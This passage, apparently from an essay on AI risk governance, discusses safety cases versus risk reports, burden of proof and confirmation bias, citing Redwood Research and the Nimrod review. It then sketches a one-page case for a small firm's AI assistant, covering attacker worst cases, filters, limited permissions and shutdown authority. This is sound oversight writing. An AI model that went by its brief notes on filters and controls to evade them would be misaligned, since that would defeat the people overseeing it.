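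Redwood Research expects the same of AI companies, which would probably not stop work if they failed to make a good case. It prefers a risk report, which compiles the main evidence for and against danger. Its essay also gives the counterargument that developers should bear the burden of proof. When evidence is scarce, a company with no duty to argue for safety can treat the lack of clear danger as permission to proceed. Redwood Research agrees about the burden of proof but expects that requiring companies to argue for safety would mostly produce bad safety cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who specialise in safety cases, accept that confirmation bias is a credible objection to such cases.

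Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but rename the documents "risk cases", so that writers would concentrate on managing risk. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence, among others, considered and rejected risk cases. Whatever the document is called, the email company can reduce the bias by deciding beforehand which results would delay the launch, and by having someone who gains nothing from the launch write the argument for leaving the assistant off. Whoever makes the decision should receive both arguments and every failed test.

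The Nimrod safety case cost several hundred thousand pounds and missed the danger, so spending more does not guarantee a better case. Haddon-Cave recommended a short, plain document, proportionate to the risk, that the organisation writes itself with the people who operate the system. The document can refer to test records without reproducing them.

For a firm of eight people, a one-page case may be enough. The page lists what the assistant may read and do, the two or three worst things an attacker could achieve, what prevents each of them, the date and result of the last check, any open doubts, the changes that require a new check, and who can switch the assistant off. Such a firm can't afford to measure a filter's failure rate, so it should choose permissions that limit the harm when the filter fails. If the assistant can't open files, send messages or change payments, someone can probably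 confirm those limits in an afternoon. If the firm later wants the assistant to send mail, it should add the evidence for that permission to the page before granting it.
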